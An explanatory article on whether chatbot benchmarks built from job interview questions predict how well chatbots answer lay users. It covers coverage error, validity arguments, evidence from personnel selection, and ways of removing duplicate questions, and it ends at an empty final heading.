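# Job interview questions as a stand-in for ordinary users' questions in chatbot evaluation

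## What it means to test a chatbot with job interview questions

Researchers commonly test a chatbot by giving it a fixed set of questions and grading its answers. The questions and grading rules together are called a benchmark. Some researchers use an interview-question test set, which takes its prompts from questions that employers ask, or reportedly ask, job candidates in a profession such as cybersecurity or data science.

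A typical interview question is "What is the difference between Symmetric and Asymmetric encryption?", which *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) took from a popular list of cybersecurity interview questions. Whoever asks, a good answer explains that symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble data, while asymmetric encryption uses a pair of keys. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found some four million posts asking for help on the discussion site. One was also about cybersecurity, from a Facebook user who wrote, "someone hacked my account and I can't reclaim it". A good answer to this user depends on details the post doesn't mention, such as whether the hacker has changed the email address on the account.

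People also bring such troubles to chatbots. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found requests like "Write a detailed appeal to Google to unblock my account" in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A lay user is someone without professional training in a field who asks a chatbot about it. The open question is whether a chatbot's score on interviewers' questions predicts how well it would answer lay users. Chatbots that conduct job interviews for employers and studies in which researchers interview people about their chatbot use have similar names but are separate subjects.

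### The method in five steps

1. **Choose a profession.** The choice also fixes the field about which the score will count as evidence.
2. **Collect interview questions.** Testers find them on websites that help candidates prepare, in books, and in candidates' reports of their own interviews. Pricope (2025), in *HardML*, assembled about 400 questions on data science and machine learning from sources such as Glassdoor, a site where employees and candidates review companies, and devised many of them from ideas in textbooks and papers.
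3. **Remove duplicates.** Near-duplicates, meaning questions that ask the same thing in different words, would otherwise count twice. Even exact repeats can slip through: among the 40 questions that Patwardhan and colleagues used, one appears twice, word for word.
4. **Put the questions to the chatbot.** The tester usually sends each question on its own, with no earlier conversation, and may send it several times because a chatbot's answers vary.
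5. **Grade the answers.** The grader may be a person, a program or another language model, and needs some standard of a good answer. Pricope wrote model answers and then converted the questions to multiple choice, a format that only about half of them survived. Patwardhan and colleagues measured, among other things, how closely a model's repeated answers agreed with one another.

The score depends on the grading rule as well as on the chatbot. OpenAI's o1, the best of the six models that Pricope tried in January 2025, solved 70% of the 100 questions in the finished test. When Pricope gave partial credit for picking some of the right options and no wrong ones, o1 scored 75%.

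### Two conclusions from one score

A reader may conclude from a high score that the chatbot knows what a competent member of the profession knows, that it will serve lay users well, or both. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

Researchers who use hiring material are mostly interested in professional knowledge or work. Pricope presents the data science questions as a measure of knowledge and reasoning in that field. Patwardhan and colleagues ask whether companies can rely on language models in their security operations. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) goes furthest in treating the model as an applicant. It describes an experiment that gave language models a standard hiring questionnaire to see whether they would be feasible candidates. Even conclusions about professional knowledge need some care, because multiple-choice grading gives full marks for a correct guess. Pricope noticed that one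 model sometimes chose a numerical answer because it looked about the right size, without working it out.

Testing a chatbot with job interview questions doesn't show how well it would help an ordinary user, such as someone whose Facebook account has been hacked. Readers can easily apply the results to such users by mistake, though, because someone who learns that a chatbot did well on "cybersecurity questions" may reasonably assume that these include questions about a hacked account.

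Some evidence from medicine suggests that good scores on professional questions may not carry over to other settings. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models performed on real clinical records. Both tasks involve professional material, so the finding does not measure how well models answer patients. Moving from job interview questions to lay users' questions changes who is asking as well as the task, so the results could diverge more. A chatbot could also do worse on interview questions than on users' questions. For example, it might explain encryption badly but correctly tell a user where to find Facebook's account recovery form.

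### Target population and sampling frame

The conclusion about lay users mostly concerns questions that are not on the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and described the items in any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In survey research terms, the target population is all the questions that lay users would ask the chatbot in the field, each counted as often as people ask it. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which the tester draws the test questions.

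Suppose visitors to a town library ask its chatbot 100 questions about computer security in one month. Those questions are the target population. A tester wants to know how well the chatbot serves the visitors but has no access to their questions, so the tester uses a list of 20 job interview questions instead. That list is the sampling frame.

| Type of question | Visitors' questions | Interview list | Share the chatbot answers well |
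|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a lost or hacked account | 50 | 0 | 40% |
| Whether a message is a scam | 30 | 2 | 50% |
| What a term means | 20 | 14 | 100% |
| How two technologies differ | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The question mix is the share of questions in a set that belong to each type. Questions asking for a definition make up 20% of the visitors' questions and 70% of the interview list. The chatbot answers 19 of the 20 interview questions well (95%) and 55 of the visitors' 100 questions well (55%).

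Part of that gap is coverage error, which arises when the sampling frame leaves out some of the target population or includes questions from outside it. Both happen in the library, where the list has no questions about lost accounts, which are half of what visitors ask, and has four comparisons of technologies that no visitor asked for. The tester could correct an unbalanced mix by giving the definitions less weight, but weighting can't make up for the missing account questions because the list has none to weight.

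A longer list of the same kind would not help either. Drawing questions at random from a list supports a claim about the rest of that list, and the visitors' questions are not on it. Sampling the right population unevenly causes a related problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response themselves. With a non-random sample of those ratings, the error in the average persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also give the same result repeatedly while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

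Testers often use whatever questions are at hand, a practice known as convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part. They illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problem setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score there would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. A list of interview questions is a convenience sample with the same weakness, because its questions were chosen for hiring rather than for testing chatbots.

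### The argument from the score to lay users

It is tempting to ask whether an interview-question test set is valid, but the question is incomplete. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, follow a tradition in educational testing that treats validity as a property of the interpretation someone gives to a score. The same test can support one interpretation and fail to support another. They write the general form as

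$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M* is the measurement, *I* is the inference someone wants to draw, and *A* is the set of further assumptions that the inference needs. Their procedure is to define the inference, state the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Here *M* is the chatbot's score on the interview questions and *I* is the conclusion that it would answer lay users' questions about equally well. A validity argument is the chain of claims that must hold for a score to support such a conclusion. For lay users it has four claims:

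1. **The topics match.** The interview questions cover the subjects that lay users ask about.
2. **The frequencies match.** Each topic and each type of question has about the same share in the test set as in the target population.
3. **The wording matches.** The interview questions resemble lay users' messages closely enough that the chatbot would handle both equally well.
4. **The grading matches what users need.** An answer that earns a high grade would help the lay user who asked.

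The claim about topics has some support. Kim and colleagues read 450 security and privacy prompts from real users and classed a third of them as general knowledge. Some were short factual questions such as "What is covert channel?", and 43 of the 450 fell into a group of mostly multiple-choice questions in the style of exams or professional certificates. An interviewer could have asked many of these. But the sample held 50 prompts from each of nine categories, regardless of category size, so the one-third figure can't be applied to security prompts in general. The users in that collection were also probably more interested in technology than most people, and those who pasted in certification questions may have been training for the profession.

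The frequency of each topic in a set of interview questions is harder to defend. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, examined 945 prompts from public preparation material for software interviews, and states that the analysis does not estimate how often employers use a prompt. Once a tester removes duplicates, every question on a list counts once, whether interviewers ask it daily or hardly ever. The share of questions on each topic therefore need not match real interviews, and there is even less reason to expect it to match what lay users ask. Of the Reddit posts that Thomas and colleagues studied, 29% concerned scams. A test set would give scams the same share only by chance or if the tester chose it deliberately.

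Wording matters because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. An interview question is usually one complete sentence in the vocabulary of the field, whereas a user of the password manager 1Password began a request for help on Reddit by saying they were "in a bit of a panic". Users' slang can also cause errors. Kim and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 4 model misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. A test made up of textbook terms would probably miss that mistake.

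The claim about grading can fail even if the questions are perfect. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, wrote 450 security, privacy and safety questions from Reddit posts and graded the answers on their facts and their delivery, including whether the most important point came first and whether the answer gave the user more to do than the question called for. GPT 5.0 and Qwen 3 scored 85% and 83% on the facts that a good answer should include, but their rates of the delivery faults that the grading penalized were 14% and 86%. A grader who checked only for the right facts would have seen almost no difference between them. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, took their questions from the help pages of security organizations and companies, and also graded whether an answer began by responding to the question. Checking whether a model's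 repeated answers agree does not show whether all of them bury the one step that the user needs.

All four claims have to hold. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Strong evidence that the topics match doesn't make up for bad grading. Reynolds also explains how a gap between a benchmark and real work can go unnoticed when the same noun describes both. A benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", and the shared label makes the benchmark score seem to apply to the firm's work. The label "cybersecurity questions" can mislead in the same way when it covers both interview questions and ordinary users' questions.

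A much stronger chatbot will probably do better on both interviewers' questions and lay users' questions, because strong models tend to do well on everything. Interview questions may therefore put such chatbots in the right order even if the scores don't predict how many lay users get a good answer. But for the same reason, *Gold vs. Translation* notes, any two benchmarks will correlate unless the researcher accounts for general model strength. Such a correlation is weak evidence that interview questions resemble lay users' questions, and it does little to help someone choose between two chatbots of similar strength.

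## What employers' questions are written to find out

Employers ask interview questions mainly to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. The US Office of Personnel Management's guide for federal agencies, *Structured Interviews* (2008), explains how to score candidates' answers and use the scores to screen or rank candidates.

A question that every candidate answers equally well doesn't help an employer rank them, however important its subject. When a job calls for more skills than one interview can cover, OPM's *Structured Interviews* question-and-answer page suggests keeping the skills that best distinguish successful employees, or those that current employees lack. Someone testing a chatbot for lay users has no reason to drop the easy questions. If many library visitors ask how to reset a password, the chatbot has to answer that well, even though an interviewer probably wouldn't ask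 a security professional about it.

Employers also use interviews for more than ranking applicants. Wingate and Bourdage, in *What are interviews for?*, spoke to 29 experienced interviewers and found three broad goals: assessing the applicant, making a good impression and informing the applicant about the job. Hard questions can help make that impression. Ash, Shukla and Sockin (2025), in *Interviews*, studied 500,000 reports on Glassdoor and found that candidates for high-paying jobs were more likely to turn down an offer if they thought the interview was easy. They also ran an experiment with 1,325 applicants for a data science job. Applicants who got an easy technical test wrote less about why they fit the job and checked on their application less often. An employer may therefore gain from a hard question even when an easier one would sort the candidates just as well.

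Some interview questions have little to do with the job. According to *Employers should use science to optimize job interviews* (2024), some experienced interviewers in Canada still believed in asking "oddball" questions or catching applicants off guard.

### Knowledge, situational and behavioral questions

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale. *Are we asking the right questions?* (Hartwell, Johnson and Posthuma, 2019) lists four major types of question for such interviews. Background questions, on topics such as education and work history, concern only the candidate. The other three types look more like possible chatbot prompts.

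Knowledge questions are about the field itself, like the earlier question about symmetric and asymmetric encryption. A lay user could plausibly ask that one word for word, but only after seeing both terms somewhere, perhaps in an app's settings. Someone who has never heard the word "phishing" will describe a strange email instead.

Situational questions describe a problem at work and ask what the candidate would do. In OPM's example, an angry client comes to the candidate's desk and says that her check is overdue, she has bills to pay and no one will help her. The client might ask a chatbot how to get her check, but a lay user wouldn't ask how to handle an angry client. A cybersecurity interviewer might ask what a candidate would do if an employee clicked a link in a fake email. Someone who clicked such a link at home could bring a chatbot nearly the same problem, but would need a different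 answer. The professional might check the company's network for other victims, while the home user needs to know which password to change and how.

Behavioral questions are about what the candidate has done. OPM's *Structured Interviews* web page gives the example "Describe a situation where you analyzed and interpreted information." A lay user would have no reason to ask a chatbot this. A chatbot has no career to describe, so the tester would have to grade either a refusal or an invented story. A job seeker might paste the question into a chatbot to prepare for an interview, but they would be asking for help with interviewing.

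### Known-answer questions and requests for help

Someone who asks a known-answer question already knows the answer and wants to see whether the other person does. Knowledge questions fit this exactly. Situational questions come close, because in a structured interview the interviewers agree on what makes an acceptable answer. Behavioral questions fit less well, because the interviewer knows what a good account would include but doesn't know what the candidate did.

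A lay user who asks for help doesn't know the answer and so may not notice a mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly claims that a padlock icon in the browser proves a website is honest. An interviewer would mark the answer down, but a user who asked because of a suspicious message claiming to be from a bank might type a password into a fake site. A test that takes off one point for each wrong answer penalizes this error no more than a muddled definition of a rarely used term.

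A job candidate who answers badly may not get the job, but when a chatbot answers badly, the person harmed is the user who follows the answer.

Interviewers and lay users also supply different amounts of context. OPM wants interview questions to be clear and concise, and its question about the overdue check includes the facts a candidate needs. If an answer lacks detail, the interviewer can ask a follow-up question. Lay users choose what to mention, often without knowing which details matter, so the chatbot may have to ask the follow-up questions, and a test of self-contained questions doesn't check whether it will.

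### How well interviews predict job performance

Employers have some evidence that structured interviews work. Personnel psychologists usually measure this by the correlation between interview scores and ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, went back over earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and ranked structured interviews first among the selection methods they compared. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the new estimates beside those from a much-cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter:

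| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The estimates fell largely because the researchers changed how they corrected for range restriction. Employers tend to hire people who score well, so researchers can often observe job performance only among people with similar scores, which makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Earlier meta-analyses therefore adjusted the correlations upward, generally by an amount taken from studies of applicants, where range restriction can be severe. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never used the method under study to hire them. Range restriction in those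 studies was usually small, so the adjustment was too large.

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in job performance. It is also an average over very different settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation would fall below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, call this inconsistency concerning and suggest several causes, including the wording of questions and candidates' speaking ability. They describe a tax accountant who knows the field but seems distant in the interview and may lose out to a livelier candidate with less technical skill. Someone grading a chatbot could make the same mistake, since chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong.

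Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking misleading because it compares correlations adjusted for range restriction with others that aren't. They also object to ranking methods such as interviews against traits such as cognitive ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer both objections and argue that most of the criticism is unrelated to "conservative estimation", their rule of leaving out an adjustment when there is no sound basis for its size. The dispute makes the exact figure of 0.42 less certain but gives little reason to doubt that structured interviews predict performance to some degree.

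The 0.42 for structured interviews also covers many kinds of question. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) points out that interviews can measure virtually any knowledge, skill or ability. Hartwell and colleagues compared four question types in one study and report that ratings of background, situational and past-behavior answers significantly predicted job performance. They do not list the fourth type, job knowledge, among the significant predictors. One study can't settle this, especially since separate job knowledge tests did well in Sackett and colleagues' estimates. But knowledge questions are the easiest type to put to a chatbot, and the 0.42 may not apply to them even among people.

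### Why the correlation does not carry over to a chatbot

People usually learn a field's vocabulary along with other abilities. Someone who can explain two kinds of encryption has probably taken a course or worked with both, and solved some practical problems in doing so. The interviewer may care little about the explanation itself and treat it as a sign of that experience.

A chatbot can learn the definition from the many texts that contain it, and may recite it correctly without the other abilities a person who knew it would have, such as noticing that a user has left out an important detail. The HelpBench results showed that a model can also give the right facts but deliver them badly.

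The link between answering well and doing the job well can weaken in people too. Sackett and colleagues note that study and practice can raise candidates' scores more readily on knowledge tests than on tests of cognitive ability or personality. A candidate who memorizes 50 model answers the night before an interview may do well without being any better at the job.

Situational and behavioral questions also depend on assumptions about people. OPM's guide justifies situational questions by saying that people's intentions are closely tied to what they do, and behavioral questions by saying that past behavior best predicts future behavior. A tester would need separate evidence that a chatbot treats a worried client the way it describes in its answer.

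The personnel studies measured job performance, so even if their findings applied perfectly to chatbots, they wouldn't show how well a chatbot helps ordinary users. A security engineer may do excellent work for an employer and still be bad at helping a relative recover an email account.

Scores on interview questions might still predict how well chatbots help lay users. To find out, researchers would have to give a range of chatbots both kinds of question and control for each model's general strength. The correlation among human candidates can't replace that experiment.

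### The case for using interview questions anyway

A small team about to launch a cybersecurity chatbot has no users yet, so it has no record of what they ask. Interview questions are available immediately and contain nobody's private messages. They often come with reference answers and cover concepts the chatbot will need to give sound advice. Some even ask the candidate to explain something to a client. Without these questions, the team may end up not testing the chatbot at all.

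Interview questions are easy to find, even before a product has its own user records. Indeed's *Job interview questions*, a page for employers on a job-search site, advertises thousands of them for over 500 job titles. But a team without users can also consult public requests for help, such as the Reddit posts that Thomas and colleagues studied.

The privacy argument is strong. A question about encryption reveals nothing personal, while a request to recover an account may include a name, an email address and details of a quarrel with a former partner. But leaving out personal circumstances also makes the test less realistic, because the chatbot never has to work out which of them matter.

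Reference answers save work when they exist and are good. OPM's procedure has experienced employees write sample answers for each level of skill, and Indeed offers employers advice on judging answers to common questions, but Pricope had to write model answers for the data science test. Employers' grading standards also reward expertise for its own sake. The top level of OPM's scale for technical skills requires "comprehensive, expert understanding of concepts and processes". A user who is locked out of an account needs to know what to do next, which may be hard to find in a comprehensive answer.

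The argument about core concepts is strongest when an employer has chosen the questions carefully. OPM tells agencies to start with a job analysis, which identifies a job's tasks and the skills they require. A chatbot that doesn't understand what two-factor authentication protects against will probably give users bad advice about it, so a low score on basic concepts is a useful warning. A high score is less informative because a structured interview typically assesses only four to six skills, and the concepts that matter most in a job, such as how to divide a company's network into separate zones, may matter little to someone at home. Interview questions may not fit even professionals' own work, so that needs checking too, as Romaniuk did for software engineers.

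Questions about explaining something to a client give the strongest support for using interview questions as a stand-in, because a good answer has to make sense to a lay person. For example, an interviewer might ask a candidate to explain two-factor authentication to a client who has never heard of it. Grading a chatbot's answers to such questions for clarity could give some evidence of how well it serves lay users who want to know what a term means. In the library example, 20 of the visitors' 100 questions were of this kind. But the client is imaginary, so they have no real problem to solve, such as recovering a hacked account, and can't say when an explanation makes no sense to them.

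### How often interviewers ask each question

To make a question set representative of real interviews, a tester would need to know how often interviewers ask each question. Few researchers have measured this, but Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) did in *AVI-Personality*, while choosing questions for a collection of recorded mock interviews. They began with 86 questions from earlier research and kept 61 that were open-ended, revealed something about personality and suited many jobs. They then asked 17 professional recruiters at a Dutch consultancy, who averaged about ten years' experience, to rate on a three-point scale how often they used each question.

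The average of all 17 recruiters' ratings was quite reliable, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement) of 0.88 out of a possible 1. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, this implies an agreement of only about 0.30 between individual recruiters, so a tester who asked just one or two would get much less reliable ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used these ratings and the judgments of four personality experts to choose two questions. The first is about the candidate's greatest strengths and weaknesses as an employee, and the second is about how the candidate's best friend would describe them. No lay user would ask a chatbot either question to get help with computer security.

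The study can't supply frequencies for a cybersecurity or data science test, because the researchers removed questions about knowledge and specific jobs before the recruiters rated anything. Its frequencies are also rough, since the recruiters rated questions from memory on a three-point scale. A tester could ask security managers to rate a list of technical questions the same way and give the common ones more weight. The weighted set would be closer to what interviewers ask, but it may be no closer to what lay users ask.

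## How the question lists are collected and duplicates removed

An interviewer might ask a security candidate "What is a VPN?", and a lay user who has seen an advertisement for a VPN might ask a chatbot the same question. A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts a device's internet traffic and sends it through another computer. The question gets into an interview-question test set only if an interviewer asks it and a candidate remembers and posts it, or if someone who runs a preparation site makes it up. A researcher then has to select it.

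### From the interview to the test set

The first filter is that employers prefer questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, so an interviewer may skip the VPN question and ask how two VPN protocols differ.

After the interview, a candidate has to remember the question and have a reason to post it. Glassdoor provides a reason by giving contributors a year's access to what others have posted. Ash and colleagues explain that an interview report is one of four kinds of contribution that qualify. They also cite earlier research that found this exchange reduces the share of extreme opinions in employer reviews, so interview reports probably don't come only from people with a grievance.

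The interview questions come disproportionately from well-paid fields. Management, finance, computing, engineering, law and healthcare account for 32% of full-time employment in the United States but 57% of Glassdoor's interview reports. A tester will therefore find plenty of questions for software engineers but fewer for phone salespeople, although phone shop customers may ask questions much closer to those of lay users.

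The question lists also depend on what candidates remember. Candidates wrote about half of the reports in the same calendar quarter as the interview and the rest later. Ash and colleagues found that people who had accepted the job were more likely to call the interview easy if they wrote later, while those who had turned it down were more likely to call it difficult. If people's general impression of an interview shifts like this, they are unlikely to remember the exact wording of a question. They will probably also remember a question that stumped them better than one they answered easily. Ash and colleagues left out reports submitted more than two years after the interview, and a tester collecting questions from such reports could do the same.

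Questions that a site's editor invents don't come from interviews. An editor needs questions that job seekers will want to practice and that have an answer the site can print, which favors definitions and comparisons over problems where the right answer depends on the details. Editors can also copy from one another, and a short question that makes sense on its own is easier to copy than one that depends on a diagram or on the candidate's previous answer. After a few rounds of copying, a question that one editor made up may look like a standard interview question.

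The researcher then picks the questions that suit the study. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests whether language models mark down job candidates who hedge with phrases such as "I think". Its 100 interview questions came from Indeed, the data science site Kaggle and the recruitment company Turing, and covered ten categories. Each question needed two answers with the same content, one hedged and one confident. This requirement makes sense for studying hedging, but it probably favors questions with answers of at least a sentence or two. Anyone who reused the list to test a chatbot's knowledge would get the same skew, even though their test wouldn't need it.

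### 945 software engineering questions

Romaniuk's study of software interviews shows how much information can be lost between the websites and the finished set. The questions came from LeetCode and HackerRank, two sites where programmers practice for interviews, and from public code repositories, Reddit discussions and other preparation sites. The resulting file had 1,001 records, each with a question, the closest task in real software work and a score for the distance between the two.

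Romaniuk removed spaces at the start and end of each question, ignored the difference between capital and small letters, and grouped questions whose text was then identical. This left 947 groups. Two of them contained records with conflicting scores, and Romaniuk dropped both instead of deciding which score was right. The analysis covers the remaining 945 questions:

| Score | Meaning | Questions | Share |
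|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closely matches routine engineering work | 410 | 43.4% |
| 2 | Often applies in professional practice | 351 | 37.1% |
| 3 | Useful, but specialized or occasional | 111 | 11.7% |
| 4 | Rarely comes up in routine development | 46 | 4.9% |
| 5 | Mainly academic, specialized or for interviews | 27 | 2.9% |

About 80% of the questions scored 1 or 2, which is evidence against the common complaint that software interviews have nothing to do with the job. But the standard was generous, since a question scored well if the knowledge behind it could plausibly help in an ordinary software project, even if no engineer would have to recite the answer at work.

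There is no sign that a second person checked the scores. The repeated questions happen to allow a small check, because some were scored more than once. The file had 54 more records than groups, so at most 54 groups contained a repeat. Two of those groups, or at least one in 27, had conflicting scores. That rate is not alarming, but it only measures consistency, and a second reader might have disagreed with many of the scores.

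A low score also doesn't indicate whether lay users would ask the question. Finding out why a program keeps using more memory is routine engineering work, but someone who has never written a program won't ask a chatbot how to do it. In a test meant to represent lay users, a question's closeness to professional work could even be a sign that it doesn't belong.

Romaniuk did not record which website each question came from, so nobody can tell whether the 54 surplus records came from sites copying one another, from writers thinking of the same question independently or from the same page being saved twice. It is also impossible to check whether a candidate reported a particular question or an editor invented it. Romaniuk also notes that the 945 different texts may include the same question in different words, so the number of different questions may be smaller.

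### From 400 questions to HardML

HardML started as interview preparation material for job seekers. Pricope wanted questions for the site neuraprep.com and only later, out of curiosity, tried them on language models. HardML is therefore an example of the same person being both editor and researcher.

The roughly 400 starting questions came from sources including Glassdoor, books, papers, Blind (a forum where employees post anonymously), Quora, YouTube and Pricope's own writing. Pricope looked especially for recent interviews and for ideas in papers from 2023 and 2024. Pricope then wrote a model answer for each question, listed the main ideas that a perfect answer would contain and reworded some of the questions. This took most of the project's six months because many of the questions had no reliable answer. By the end of this step, the document was more than 150 pages long.

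Pricope then tried to convert the questions to multiple choice, with one or more correct options for each, and discarded about half because they could not be adapted "without compromising their essence and level of difficulty". *HardML* does not list the discarded questions, but the format suggests that many were open-ended. A multiple-choice question needs an answer short enough to print as an option and wrong options that an expert can't dismiss at a glance. "How would you design a system that recommends films?" has many good answers, and an interviewer would judge them mostly by the explanation. Lay users' requests for advice are hard to convert for the same reason, so a multiple-choice test will tend to leave them out.

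Pricope alone judged the difficulty of the remaining questions, putting 100 hard ones in HardML and 85 easier ones in EasyML. A third of HardML is about deep learning (the use of large neural networks), and only 9% is about statistics. Senior machine learning engineers whom Pricope knew got about 5.5 out of 8 questions right on short quizzes drawn from HardML. Questions this hard are useful for comparing strong models, but a beginner working on a spreadsheet is unlikely to need answers that senior engineers get wrong.

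As a last step, Pricope compared HardML with text on the internet and reworded anything too similar. This was partly to reduce contamination, which occurs when a model's training text contains test questions or their answers. A model that has seen an answer may repeat it without being able to work it out. The rewording makes HardML a better test of reasoning but a less accurate record of what interviewers ask, because the questions most likely to match something online are the most widely copied ones, whose wording candidates are most likely to have seen.

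### Matching the words

Any collection drawn from several lists will contain repeats. A tester usually looks for the obvious ones first, then for questions with the same meaning but different wording.

Removing duplicates starts with normalizing the text, which means removing differences that don't matter. *Unsupervised Question Duplicate and Related Questions Detection in e-learning platforms* (Chowdhary, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes QDup, a tool built for a bank of 114,804 school questions. QDup strips out web formatting and punctuation and replaces chemical symbols with full names, so "Cl" becomes "chlorine". A cybersecurity list would need a similar dictionary to match "2FA" with "two-factor authentication".

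After that, a program can look for exact matches. This step takes little compute and is almost never wrong, and it would have caught the repeated question in Patwardhan and colleagues' cybersecurity set. The number of duplicates it catches depends on how the text is normalized. Romaniuk's method matches "What is a VPN?" with "what is a vpn?" but not with "What is a VPN", because it keeps the question mark.

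To find questions that are similar without being identical, a program can compare how many words they share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If *A* is the set of words in one question and *B* the set of words in the other, it is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of words that appear in both questions divided by the number that appear in at least one. It runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words.

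Suppose a list contains "what is a vpn", "explain vpn" and "what is a vlan". The first two are duplicates, but the third has little to do with a VPN. A VLAN, or virtual local area network, divides one physical network into separate ones, so an office can keep its guests' laptops away from its payroll system.

| Pair | Words in both | Words in at least one | Score | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
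| "what is a vpn" and "what is a vlan" | what, is, a | what, is, a, vpn, vlan | 3/5 = 0.6 | No |
| "explain vpn" and "what is a vpn" | vpn | explain, vpn, what, is, a | 1/5 = 0.2 | Yes |

No threshold handles both pairs correctly, because the two duplicate VPN questions score lower than the pair made up of a VPN question and the VLAN question, which are different. If the tester merges every pair that scores 0.5 or more, the VLAN question may disappear while both VPN questions stay. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 merges the two VPN questions, but it also merges the VLAN question with them.

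Ignoring common words such as "what", "is", "a" and "explain" fixes this example, because only "vpn" and "vlan" are left to compare. But lists of common words often include "not", and ignoring it can make questions that differ only by a negation look identical. Chowdhary and colleagues warn about such questions, giving the example "What is not an example of a metal?", which would then match "What is an example of a metal?" Spelling out the abbreviations doesn't help, because "what is a virtual private network" and "what is a virtual local area network" share five of eight words, which raises the score slightly, to 0.625.

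QDup therefore uses word overlap only to narrow the search. It discards pairs that score below 0.4, then checks whether the two questions in each remaining pair name the same people and organizations, share at least 70% of their key phrases, and either both contain a negation or neither does. Chowdhary and colleagues count two questions as duplicates only if their correct answers are also equivalent, so "What is GDP?" and "What is the significance of GDP?" are different questions, although they share half their words. When two researchers judged the results for 100 questions, QDup was right 81.5% of the time. But it would never merge "explain vpn" with "what is a vpn", because their score of 0.2 is below the cutoff.

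### Matching the meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For two made-up embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) applies the same formula to 1,024-number embeddings of test questions.

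Embeddings can match "explain vpn" with "what is a vpn", which mean the same thing but have only one word in common. They are less reliable at separating questions on the same subject that need different answers. Companies run into this problem with semantic caching, which saves money by storing a chatbot's answers and reusing them for similar questions. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) points out that "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" can get very similar embeddings, and a customer who receives the wrong answer could lose an account they meant to keep. A tester who merges these two questions as duplicates loses a test question.

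Xin and Abouelseoud measured how often this happens at different thresholds, using short search queries and longer prompts from a site where people compare chatbots:

| Prompts | Threshold | Requests that got a stored answer | Requests that got a wrong stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Longer prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
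| Longer prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, two in five of the stored answers returned for search queries were wrong. At 0.99, about one in eight were wrong, but far fewer requests got a stored answer. These figures somewhat overstate the errors, because a human check found that some of the labels marking answers as wrong were unreliable. The tests also used different embedding models for search queries and long prompts, so length may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, most interview questions are closer in length to a search query than to a long prompt, which is a reason to be careful with them.

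Chowdhary and colleagues also tried embeddings alone, treating the nearest neighbors of each school question as its duplicates. This was right only 51.5% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to embeddings, since every question has a nearest neighbor even if the bank contains no duplicate. A similarity threshold would have removed some of those false matches.

### Setting the threshold

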